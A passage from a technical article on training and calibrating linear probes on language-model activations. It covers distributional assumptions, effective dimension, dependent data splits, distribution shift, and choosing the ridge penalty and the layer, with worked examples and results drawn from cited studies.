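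Real activations satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. A non-Gaussian shape often does little harm, but dependence between examples can make even a probe's test accuracy meaningless.

### How Gaussian are activations?

Many transformers have massive activations, a few coordinates of the residual stream whose values are very large regardless of the input. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) measures their size by excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and grows when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. A coordinate with nearly the same large value for every text works like a second intercept, so it does little harm to an unpenalized probe. Extreme values that occur in only some texts do more harm because those texts can dominate the fit.

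Non-Gaussian values can also build up from layer to layer when residual connections carry them forward. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that a network without residual connections can average these values out at each layer, as long as training preserves enough mixing between coordinates.

A probe's logit may not be close to normally distributed, because it is a weighted sum of thousands of activation coordinates that are not independent. If they were independent, the sum would be close to normal even if the coordinates were not. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined sums with random weights in protein language models. At layer 8 of the model ESM3, the sums were nearly normal. At layer 29, they had an excess kurtosis of 1.11, with far more extreme values than a normal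 distribution. The kurtosis of the individual coordinates had a correlation of 0.97 with the kurtosis of the sums. The numbers may differ for text models, but checking them takes only one pass over the stored activations.

### When Gaussian theory applies to other data

Universality means that a result proved for Gaussian data also holds for other data with the same averages and covariances. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, distinguish three versions of this claim:

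- Performance universality: error rates are the same as for Gaussian data.
- Score universality: the logit of a new example is normally distributed.
- Minimizer universality: the fitted coefficients are normally distributed.

Gaussian theory can predict a linear model's error correctly even when the model's scores are not normal. Yaakoubi and colleagues simulated 50 examples in 30 dimensions, where each coordinate had a distribution with two peaks. A linear model trained on squared error had the error that the theory predicts, although its scores were clearly not normal. The prediction failed when they mixed absolute error into the loss.

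Logistic regression doesn't use squared error, so it needs further conditions. According to Yaakoubi and colleagues, the logit of a new example is approximately the sum of two parts. One is the logit from the average fitted coefficients, which keeps the shape of the data's distribution along the informative direction. The other comes from thousands of small coefficient errors and is normally distributed. The logit is therefore normal only if the data are normal along the informative direction. This result depends on a conjecture that extends a theorem about Gaussian data, and their simulations support it.

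Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, reach a similar conclusion for two classes. In their model, each example combines many independent factors, a few of which differ between the classes. Gaussian theory correctly predicts training and test error if those few factors are normally distributed within each class. The thousands of others can have almost any symmetric distribution. This is encouraging for probes, unless the signal comes from something either present or absent, such as a particular phrase.

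Two of Mai and Liao's conditions are doubtful for activations. The first is that every direction has comparable variance. The second excludes data in which each example has its own random scale, so that all its coordinates tend to be large or small together. Earlier work that they summarize shows that error rates for such data depend on how the scale varies. A random scale would also produce heavy-tailed sums like those at layer 29 of ESM3.

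Calibration is more sensitive to the shape of the data's distribution than the error rate is. Suppose the earlier probe, with five training examples per dimension, has the same coefficient inflation and noise, but the true logit is always either 2.24 or −2.24, which keeps its variance the same. By Bayes' rule, 89% of examples scored 0.95 are then positive, compared with 75% for Gaussian data. Of examples scored 0.999, 90% are positive instead of 94%, because no true probability exceeds 90%. The probe is overconfident in both cases, but a correction based on the Gaussian curve would be wrong for the two-valued logits.

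### Is a linear logit adequate?

If each class forms a Gaussian cloud and the two clouds differ only in their mean, the log-odds are exactly linear in the activations. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern close to this for factual correctness, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. In nine models, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries came within 0.02 AUC of a linear probe. Describing each class by two or three clusters instead of one worsened the results by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points.

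*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that small neural networks performed no differently from linear probes at predicting whether a model can answer a question. These comparisons don't show that the sigmoid has the right shape, but Clarté and colleagues found that a slightly wrong link function does little harm. The linear model can fail for other reasons. On very long prompts, for example, Google's averaged linear probe missed almost every attack.

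### Effective dimension

Activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that the variance along the j-th principal component follows a power law, proportional to 1/jᵃ for some exponent a. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses the same model for transformer feed-forward layers, and notes that if a is above 2, the leading directions hold most of the variance however wide the layer is.

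A ridge penalty mainly suppresses coefficients along directions with little variance. The effective dimension measures how many directions remain:

d_eff = Σⱼ vⱼ / (vⱼ + λ/c)

Here vⱼ is the variance along direction j, λ is the ridge penalty, and c is the average of p(1 − p) over the training examples, which is at most 1/4. Along direction j, the loss has curvature about c·vⱼ and the penalty has curvature λ. Each term of the sum is the loss's share of the total curvature, so it is near 1 where the data determine the coefficient and near 0 where the penalty does.

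If five directions have variances of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and λ/c is 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01. The effective dimension is their sum, 2.5. The next table applies the formula to 4,096 directions with an average variance of 1.

| Variance along direction j | λ/c = 0.1 | λ/c = 1 | λ/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all j | 3,724 | 2,048 | 372 |
| Proportional to 1/j | 2,930 | 1,055 | 207 |
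| Proportional to 1/j² | 241 | 77 | 24 |

With 600 examples and λ/c = 1, the effective dimension per example is 3.4 when the variances are equal and 0.13 with the fastest decay. Yaakoubi and colleagues' equations contain the same kind of sum and also determine the factor that replaces c.

Without a penalty, decay does not help, because every direction with any variance counts fully. The effective dimension is then 4,096 in all three rows, and the training data are just as separable as they would be without decay. Even with a penalty, d_eff/n cannot simply replace d/n in the formulas for inflation and calibration, because the penalty also shrinks the signal. With λ/c = 1, a coefficient shrinks by about half along a direction of variance 1 and almost to zero along a direction of variance 0.01.

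The benefit therefore depends on whether the signal lies in high-variance directions. The signal for factual correctness lies only partly in those directions. In all 11 models that Cho and colleagues tested, a method that used labels to choose a few directions did better than methods that chose them without labels.

### A signal in few dimensions

The label-based method is partial least squares, which finds the directions that covary most with the labels. For two classes, the first direction is essentially the difference between the class averages. Cho and colleagues trained probes on 1 to 32 of these directions, in models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. AUC peaked with two to eight directions in every model. In GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, AUC was 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32.

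They conclude that the correctness signal itself has two to eight dimensions. The decline beyond the peak is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because partial least squares chooses each direction to fit the training labels, so later directions increasingly fit noise whatever the dimension of the signal. The peak is where another direction starts to add more noise than signal, and with more labels it could occur at a higher number of directions.

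A simple classifier, which compares an example's distances to the two class averages within the chosen subspace, needed few labels. On GPT-2, its AUC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. With 25 labels it reached 90% of the full-data AUC, but only about 70% of the full-data classifier's improvement over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.50.

Cho and colleagues also used labels to find the subspace. They fitted it on training data only, which keeps test labels from leaking in, but a developer with only 25 labels would have to find the subspace with those same 25. If they used a larger labelled set to find the subspace and the 25 labels only to locate the class averages within it, the method needs more than 25 labels in total.

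A comparison without any subspace avoids this problem. Scoring examples along the difference between the class averages in the full residual stream gave an AUC between 0.72 and 0.91, and partial least squares added only 0.03 to 0.08, so the signal is strong enough to find in the full space. Estimating class averages also takes fewer labels than estimating thousands of separate coefficients. On Qwen2 7B, the distance classifier and logistic regression were almost equal with up to 100 labels, and the distance classifier was slightly ahead with 400, at 0.907 against 0.894.

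### Does accuracy follow d/n?

Gao and colleagues, who found most activations linearly separable in their study of steering probes, also tested the theory's predictions about probe accuracy. They used two models, three datasets and two layers, for a total of 12 settings. In each setting, they trained ridge-penalized probes on random subsets of six different sizes and measured held-out accuracy.

To predict that accuracy, they used the held-out scores of a second classifier in place of the unknown true logit. They then estimated how much of the probe's logit followed these scores and how much was noise, and put both numbers into the theory's accuracy formula. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across the six sizes had a median of 0.86 and ranged from 0.60 to 1.00.

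This support is weaker than it sounds. Gao and colleagues report results for each setting at the penalty strength that gave the highest correlation, and these strengths ranged from 1/3 to 100,000. With only six sizes, even unrelated numbers reach a correlation of 0.60 about 12% of the time. Accuracy generally rises with more examples, so almost any prediction that also rises would correlate with it. The prediction also used each fitted probe's measured signal and noise, so the experiment did not test the equations that predict them from d/n.

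The experiment also could not separate the effect of d/n from that of n. The dimension d was fixed within each setting, so halving the number of examples n always doubled d/n. A better test would also vary d, for example by projecting the activations onto fewer random directions, and check whether 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions give the same accuracy as 1,000 in 2,000. The projection would have to leave the signal strength unchanged. Comparing accuracies would still not test calibration, because accuracy depends on the probe's direction and threshold.

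### Measured calibration

Several studies report the calibration of real probes. Most sort the scores into 10 or 15 bins, measure the gap between the mean score and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps. Kale compared four probe designs that estimate whether a model's answer is correct, each trained on 600 examples compressed to 128 dimensions. The table shows the average gap for probes that used activations from after the answer.

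| Probe | Factual questions | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Ridge regression | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Logistic regression was the best calibrated in every domain. Kale attributes the neural networks' larger gaps to overfitting, which fits the small training set.

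The logistic gaps are about as large as the theory would suggest. The calibration formula gives an average gap of about 0.13 for the earlier simulated probe, which had d/n = 0.2 and an AUC of 0.81. Kale's d/n was similar, at 0.21, but the comparison is rough because the true signal strength is unknown and the software applied its default penalty. Chance also contributes to the gaps, since even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an average gap of about 0.05 with 400 test examples spread evenly over ten bins.

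The gap also shrank when Kale increased the training set from 25 to 500 examples. Averaged across five models and three domains, it fell from 0.25 to 0.17 for probes that used activations from after the answer, and from 0.30 to 0.23 for probes that used activations from before it.

Probes trained on more data have done better. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate whether a model's forecast of a news event would prove correct. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a linear probe trained on 11,835 forecasts and averaged over tokens had a gap of 0.054 without recalibration, compared with 0.287 for the model's stated confidence. On the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the best linear probe had a gap of 0.097.

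In one of their experiments, with d/n close to 1, they trained a last-token probe on Qwen3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, using solutions to 3,999 mathematics problems. On harder competition problems, its gap was 0.083 and its AUC 0.89. High dimension therefore doesn't always cause severe miscalibration in practice, although an unpenalized fit at this ratio would be extremely overconfident. Calibration also depends on the probe's design. In a forecasting model derived from Qwen3 8B, attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, while a probe based on how activations vary together across the text was much better calibrated.

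Linear probes were already well calibrated on an older model, GPT-J. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the full training sets of three question-answering datasets, and the probes' probabilities were more accurate than the model's own. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the probes, which had many labelled examples while the model answered without any.

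Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, describe accuracy information in Qwen2.5 7B as well calibrated because a linear probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered correctly. That correlation doesn't measure calibration, because it would be the same if the probe's output were multiplied by three.

No published study appears to have directly tested the calibration curves predicted for the proportional regime on language model activations. The measurements above vary in task, model, penalty and probe design, so they can't isolate the effect of d/n. A direct test would train the same probe at several values of d and n, estimate the signal strength separately, and compare the share of positives at each score with the predicted curve.

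### Dependent examples

In all these formulas, n counts independent examples. A probe trained on every token of 300 texts with 100 tokens each has 30,000 activation vectors, but tokens from the same text share its topic, author and usually its label. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of examples per group and r is the correlation between examples in the same group. For r = 0.5, the 30,000 tokens are equivalent to about 594 independent examples. Longer texts would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 600.

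Templates have a similar effect. A thousand sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y" vary in only two places, so they contain little information about how truth is represented in other sentences.

Contrast pairs match a positive with a negative example on the same subject. The subject's effect on the activations largely cancels when the probe compares the two classes, which makes the difference between the classes easier to estimate. But 500 pairs cover only 500 subjects, so they give less information about how that difference varies across subjects than 1,000 unrelated examples would.

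Dependence also affects measured calibration. Sarfati and colleagues tested one of their probes on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions, and found an average calibration gap of 0.044. For a perfectly calibrated probe with evenly spread scores, chance alone would give a gap of about 0.02 if all the forecasts were independent, and about 0.06 if the ten forecasts for each question were always right or wrong together. Sarfati and colleagues therefore calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

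The most striking failures come from how the data are split into training and test sets. In one experiment, some probes on LLaMA 2 13B scored well below 50% on held-out statements, worse than guessing. The experiment used 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated ones, with a random 80% of each set for training. With 5,120 model dimensions and 2,400 training statements, d/n was 2.1, so the probes could fit quirks of the training set.

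The likely cause is that the data were balanced before the split. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and two of them end up in the test set. If both are true, the training set has three true statements about India and five false ones. A probe that has learned only to recognize India will then wrongly label both test statements false. If the test set has one true statement and one false one, the training set is balanced and the probe can only guess.

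The two test statements have the same label in 44% of random splits, so this probe has an expected accuracy of 28%. If each topic had only one pair of statements, with one in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe would be wrong every time. A probe that has learned something real can lose accuracy in the same way, though its score may stay above 50% and seem only mediocre.

The scores far below chance disappeared when the experiment was repeated with 10,000 randomly generated inputs. Another remedy is to sample the training and test sets independently with replacement, though this creates some overlap between them. Grouped data is usually better split by putting each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, as Gao and colleagues did with cities and Cho and colleagues did with questions. Training then gives the probe no information about the balance of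 labels within a test group.

### Distribution shift

Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces small-sample error, but error from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the probe is used on, can remain even with unlimited labels.

For example, suppose a model represents three features equally strongly: whether a statement is true, whether it contains a negation, and whether exactly one of these two holds. If the training set has no negations, the first and third features always agree, so a probe for truth gives them equal weight. On negated statements they always disagree and cancel out, so the probe's accuracy is 50%. Training on a million more statements without negations would not raise its accuracy, but including a modest number of negated ones would.

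Real probes show both kinds of error. When trained on 25 examples, Kale's probes that used activations from before the answer had an average gap of 0.30 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.41 on a different dataset from the same domain. With 500 examples, the gaps fell to 0.23 and 0.31, but the gap was still larger on the different dataset. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe had a gap of 0.044 on its usual kind of question, 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions based on Al Jazeera news.

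A probe trained on one dataset can rank answers worse than chance on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question-answering datasets, where the average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the AUC ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. The activations did contain a usable signal, since a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the one learned from TruthfulQA, with a cosine of 0.08. Perpendicular directions would give an AUC near 0.50 if activations varied equally in all directions, but correlated activations can push it well above or below that.

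Variety in the training data helped more. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one, the average AUC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. In the three GPT-2 models it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models are smaller and also not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

A learning curve can help a developer tell the two kinds of error apart. If performance on new examples from the training source is still improving as the developer adds labels, more of the same labels should help. If it has levelled off but performance on realistic traffic is much worse, the developer needs labels from that traffic.

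## How much does ridge regularization repair, and how should its strength be chosen?

Collecting more labels is the surest remedy for small-sample error, but labels are expensive, and a ridge penalty requires no additional ones. In theory, a penalty of the right strength removes almost all of the probe's overconfidence, but it improves the probe's direction, and therefore its ranking of examples, much less. The default strength in common software is far too weak for a typical probe, so developers have to tune it to get these benefits.

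The penalty works even when the training data are separable. With all coefficients at zero, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the labels are. The fitted coefficients must do at least as well, and the cross-entropy part of the loss can't be negative, so the penalty part is at most ln 2. This limits the length of the coefficient vector:

‖ŵ‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2 / λ)

The weight vector's length is at most 1.18 when λ = 1 and at most 29 when λ = 1/600. If the activations are uncorrelated and standardized to variance 1, this length equals the standard deviation of the logits. A weak penalty therefore guarantees a finite solution but still allows extreme scores.

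### Signal and noise in a penalized probe

The learned vector has one part along the true direction, the signal, and one part perpendicular to it, the noise. For standardized, independent Gaussian activations, the signal part contributes αγ to the standard deviation of the logits and the noise part contributes √κ·τ. The angle between the learned and the true direction depends only on their ratio:

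tan θ = √κ·τ / (αγ)

Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, extended the theory of Sur and Candès to penalized fits. With a ridge penalty, the three equations for α, τ and s become

κ²τ² = s² E[ 2σ(Q₁) σ(t)² ]

λαγ² = E[ 2σ(Q₁) Q₁ σ(t) ]

1 − κ + λs = E[ 2σ(Q₁) / (1 + s σ(t)(1 − σ(t))) ]

The symbols mean the same as before, and setting λ to zero recovers the unpenalized system. The new term in the middle equation means that the residuals stay correlated with the true logit, because the penalty keeps the coefficients from fitting all of the signal. The new term in the last equation reduces each training example's influence on its own score.

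In the earlier case, with d/n = 0.2 and γ² = 5, a penalty of λ = 0.05 lowers this influence s from 3 to about 1. Adding the positive example to the training set would then raise its probability from 27% to only 41%, instead of 57%.

Salehi and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduces both the signal and the noise, and their simulations with 250 dimensions matched the theory. The equations also have solutions where the unpenalized fit doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues restate them for probes and derive the accuracy on new examples:

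accuracy = E[ σ(γZ) Φ(mZ) + σ(−γZ) (1 − Φ(mZ)) ],  m = αγ / (√κ·τ)

Here γZ is the true logit of a new example, and Φ(mZ) is the chance that the probe classifies it as positive. The penalty affects accuracy only through m, the signal-to-noise ratio.

Solving the equations for the earlier example gives approximately these values:

| Penalty λ | Inflation factor α | Angle θ | Positives among examples scored 0.75 | Positives among examples scored 0.95 | Log loss on new examples |
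|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 32° | 60% | 75% | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 31° | 66% | 85% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 31° | 75% | 95% | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 31° | 88% | Over 99% | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 35° | No such scores | No such scores | 0.69 |

Accuracy is 73% or 74% in every row. The penalty barely changes which examples the probe gets right, but it strongly affects the log loss (the average cross-entropy). Without a penalty, the log loss is hardly better than the 0.69 of a probe that always outputs 50%.

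A penalty of 0.01 makes the coefficients the right size on average, but the probe is still overconfident because they are still noisy. The probe is calibrated only when its coefficients are about 60% of their true size, so a developer who wants calibrated probabilities should not aim for unbiased coefficients.

### Three different best penalties

Clarté and colleagues found the same shift from overconfidence to underconfidence as λ grows. They also found that the λ that gives zero calibration error depends only mildly on the score at which the error is measured. This is because averaging the sigmoid over a normal spread of true logits gives nearly another sigmoid with a gentler slope. Multiplying the logits by a single factor can therefore correct all scores at once, and the penalty does this rescaling.

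They compared this penalty with the penalties that minimize classification error and log loss, both of which a developer could find by validation. In their main comparison, with labels from a probit model and moderate noise, these two penalties gave error rates about 0.01 percentage points apart. With more noise and five examples per dimension, the two penalties were almost equal. In most settings, though, the log-loss penalty gave noticeably less overconfident scores. It was also closer to the penalty with zero calibration error, especially when there were few examples per dimension.

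The penalty that minimizes log loss does not always give a better-calibrated probe than the one that minimizes error. With few examples per dimension, it made the probe slightly underconfident. With many examples and more noise, it left the probe more overconfident than the error-minimizing penalty did.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. In its example, a logistic regression trained on 2,000 simulated examples, the two errors were smallest at different penalties, and the log loss was lowest at a penalty between them. This conflict is small in the table above because the angle hardly changes between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2. It may be larger for real activations, where the penalty suppresses some directions much more than others. A developer who plans to recalibrate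 the scores afterwards can choose the penalty based on ranking alone.

### The Bayes-optimal classifier

Clarté and colleagues also compared penalized probes with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the average over all possible coefficient vectors w:

p(x) = ∫ P(y = 1 | x, w) P(w | training data) dw

This classifier is perfectly calibrated, and no other classifier, whatever its penalty, can have a lower expected error. It requires knowing the noise level and the distribution of the true coefficients, which nobody knows for a real probe. Its error rate is 17.3% in the earlier setting with ten examples per dimension and rises to 19.8% with five.

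A ridge penalty leaves the probe overconfident even when it is based on perfect knowledge of how the true coefficients are distributed. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, which describes how large the coefficients are likely to be before the labels are seen. The fitted vector is the most probable one given that prior and the labels. Other vectors fit almost as well but give different predictions for many examples. Averaging over them would move the probabilities of those examples towards 50%, but the probe uses only one vector. In simulations by Clarté and colleagues with labels from a logistic model, the penalty that matched the true prior gave overconfident predictions and the worst average calibration of the three penalties they compared. Minimizing the error and minimizing the log loss both required stronger penalties.

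Better average calibration doesn't make every individual probability more accurate. Among examples scored 0.75, the Bayes-optimal probabilities were more spread out under the penalty that minimized log loss than under the one that minimized error.

### What C = 1 assumes

In scikit-learn, the default C = 1 means λ = 1/n. C is also the variance of the equivalent prior, so under the default a typical coefficient has a magnitude of about 1. With 4,096 independent standardized activations, coefficients of that size would give the true logit a variance of 4,096, or a standard deviation of 64, and the activations would determine nearly every label with near certainty.

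For a true logit with standard deviation γ, the variance per coefficient is γ²/d, and the matching penalty is

λ = d / (nγ²)

With 4,096 dimensions, 600 examples and γ² = 5, the formula gives λ = 1.4, compared with the default of 0.0017. The matching C is about 0.001. In the earlier example, with 800 dimensions and 4,000 examples, it gives λ = 0.04, close to the calibrated value of about 0.05. The default there would be 0.00025, so weak that the probe would behave almost as if it had no penalty.

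For real activations, the formula gives only a rough order of magnitude, because it assumes all directions have equal variance and carry equal signal. It still shows that a search over C should include values far below 1.

The effect of C also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 allows coefficients one-tenth the size to produce the same logits. Their squared length, which ridge penalizes, is then 100 times smaller, so the same C regularizes much less. Standardizing each coordinate removes this dependence and makes values of C more comparable between layers and models.

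### What tuning achieved on real activations

Gao and colleagues tested tuning the penalty strength in their study of steering probes. Their method, RAPTOR, standardizes the last-token activations using training-set means and standard deviations, then fits probes at 100 penalty strengths, from C = 0.0001 to C = 100. It selects the strength with the highest validation accuracy and refits the probe on the combined training and validation data.

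They compared RAPTOR with a fixed penalty of C = 1 and with the difference of means, which uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction. The experiment covered six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, with five random splits of each. For each method, they chose the layer with the highest validation accuracy. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the six models.

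| Dataset | Difference of means | Fixed penalty | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (locations of cities) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| STSA (film-review sentiment) | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 79.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 69.9% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Common (general claims) | 69.9% | 67.1% | 73.4% |
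| Average | 82.7% | 83.6% | 86.6% |

Tuning improved average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points at the chosen layer and by 3.52 points across all layers. The gain came mostly from the three hardest datasets. Tuning didn't help on Cities, where the classes hardly overlap. On Common, the fixed penalty (C = 1) did worse than the difference of means, which doesn't fit individual examples. We would expect these results if C = 1 lets the probe fit noise in the labels.

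These gains are larger than the one-percentage-point gain in the theoretical example. That example had five training examples per dimension and equal variance in all directions, so the penalty could hardly change the probe's direction. Real activations have very unequal variances, and standardizing the coordinates does not remove the correlations between them.

The difference-of-means probe always used an untuned threshold halfway between the two class averages, so some of its errors in this comparison may come from the threshold rather than the direction. AUC would have been a fairer measure.

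xRFM, a more complex method that can learn nonlinear boundaries, added little, averaging 86.4% at the chosen layer. Gao and colleagues did not measure calibration for any method. They tuned for accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, so their results don't show whether tuning improved the probabilities.

### Stable directions

Gao and colleagues also tested how much the learned direction depends on which examples are used for training. For three of the models, they retrained 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the training and validation data. They then averaged the absolute cosine between directions over all pairs and layers. The median of this average across the 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 for the tuned penalty, 0.81 for the fixed penalty and 0.99 for the difference of means.

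These numbers overstate how well the runs agree, because any two runs share about 80% of their data. Even with random labels, this overlap would give two difference-of-means probes a cosine of about 0.80. It also inflates the figures for the other methods, by an amount that is harder to calculate. Gao and colleagues' theory predicts a cosine of about cos²θ between probes trained on separate data, which in the earlier example is 0.71 without a penalty and 0.74 with λ = 0.05.

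A stable direction can also be wrong. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, chance differences between the classes can be large along it, so the difference of means points mostly along that coordinate every time. The absolute cosine is then close to 1 even if the coordinate is unrelated to the concept.

A steering experiment offers some evidence that the tuned directions are useful. Gao and colleagues used them to change the sentiment of generated film reviews, and a language model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each review expressed the target sentiment. The average rating was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with directions from an averaging method called GCS, and 2.88 with directions from the tuned probe. They did not test directions from the fixed penalty or the difference of means, so it's unclear whether tuning made the directions better for steering.

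### Difference of means and other alternatives

The difference of means is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty grows. At the minimum of the penalized loss,

λŵ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

With a very strong penalty, the coefficients are so small that every predicted probability is close to 50% if the classes are balanced. Every positive example then has a residual of ½ and every negative one −½, so

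ŵ ≈ (average of positives − average of negatives) / (4λ)

Ordinary logistic regression gives the most weight to examples it fits poorly, while this limit treats all examples alike. The direction has the same limit when the classes differ in size, as long as the intercept is not penalized. If the activations are standardized, the limit is the difference between the class means of the standardized values, which differs from the raw difference of means that Gao and colleagues tested.

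For independent standardized Gaussian activations and balanced classes, the angle between the difference of means and the true direction follows from

tan θ = √(d/n) / (2γc)

where c is the average of p(1 − p) over the true probabilities. With γ² = 5, c is 0.141. The angle is 35° at d/n = 0.2, slightly worse than the unpenalized fit, and 58° at d/n = 1, where an unpenalized fit no longer exists. As d/n grows, the matching ridge penalty also grows, so a well-tuned ridge probe approaches the difference of means. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that a classifier based on class averages matched logistic regression when there were at most 100 labels.

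The difference of means doesn't account for correlations between coordinates, which can make it much less accurate. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the second coordinate is just that noise. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means uses only that coordinate and classifies 63% of examples correctly. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first would cancel the noise and classify every example correctly.

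Linear discriminant analysis can find this solution. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes, which reduces the weight of directions with a lot of noise. With more dimensions than examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the method needs shrinkage:

covariance used = (1 − a) × estimated covariance + a × v × identity matrix

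Here v is the average variance of a coordinate, and a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the result is the difference of means, and smaller values use more of the estimated correlations. The method assumes that both classes have the same covariance. Estimating the covariance requires many examples, so a has to be tuned just as λ does.

One can also project the activations onto their leading principal components before training, as Kale did. This works if the signal lies in the directions with the most variance. It fails in the two-coordinate example because the shared noise dominates the first principal component. A probe that keeps only this component is right 57% of the time, less often than the difference of means. A ridge penalty relies on a milder version of the same assumption, because it suppresses low-variance directions gradually instead of discarding them.

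A sparse penalty sums the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. It sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so it suits concepts that depend on a few coordinates. In the theory of Salehi and colleagues, the penalized fit behaves as if each coefficient were a rescaled true value plus normal noise. The penalty then sets every value smaller in magnitude than a threshold to zero and moves the others towards zero by the same amount. If the threshold is twice the noise's standard deviation, 4.6% of irrelevant coordinates still get a non-zero coefficient, or about 180 out of 4,000.

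A concept may depend on many coordinates of the residual stream. If γ² = 5 and the signal is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each true coefficient is 0.035. With five examples per dimension and no penalty, the noise in each coefficient is about 0.033, so a threshold high enough to remove the noise would also remove most of the signal.

| Method | Works best when |
|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | Many coordinates each contribute a little, and high-variance directions carry much of the signal |
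| Difference of means | There are very few labels, and noise is similar in all directions |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | Both classes share a covariance that the data can partly reveal |
| Principal components | The leading components contain the signal |
| Sparse penalty | Only a few coordinates matter |

Tuned ridge is a sensible starting point because its solution approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows, and tuning the penalty on validation data sets how close the probe is to that limit. With only a few dozen labels, the choice of penalty is unreliable, and the difference of means has the advantage of needing no tuning.

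### Choosing the penalty and the layer

Validation accuracy is a poor way to choose the penalty when labels are scarce. In the theoretical example, accuracy differs by about one percentage point across penalties. With 300 validation examples, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 74% is about 2.5 points. Testing all penalties on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, but usually not enough to detect such small differences. Log loss also depends on the scale of the logits, which varies much more across penalties.

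For a few hundred labels, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Divide the data into five folds, keeping related examples in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. Within the other four, run a second cross-validation over a range of penalties, such as C from 0.0001 to 100, and a few candidate layers. Standardize the activations using only the training part of each split.
3. Choose the penalty and layer with the lowest average log loss. If the best penalty is at the end of the range, extend the range.
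4. Refit on all four folds and test once on the fold that was set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the five folds, and average the test results.
6. Run the selection once more on all the data to train the final probe.

λ should be slightly smaller when refitting on more data, because the matching penalty is proportional to 1/n. Gao and colleagues multiply λ by the ratio of old to new example counts. In scikit-learn, keeping C the same does this automatically.

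The outer folds matter because the best validation result is usually too optimistic, especially when the developer also selects the layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the probe on each has a true accuracy of 75%, and the developer measures each probe on 100 validation examples. If the measurement errors were independent, the best probe would appear to have an accuracy of about 84%. With eight candidate layers, it would still be about 81%. Real errors are correlated because the probes are tested on the same examples and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the bias is smaller but still present. Selecting by log loss also produces this bias.

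Selecting the layer can still be worthwhile. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the tuned probes had an average test accuracy of 81.9% across all layers and 86.6% at the selected layer. This 4.8-point difference is larger than the gain from tuning the penalty, and it is free of selection bias because the test examples were not used to choose the layer. With few labels, a developer can reduce the risk by searching only a few layers spread through the model, or by choosing the layer on a larger dataset for a related concept.

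## Which recalibration methods give honest probabilities and alarm rates?

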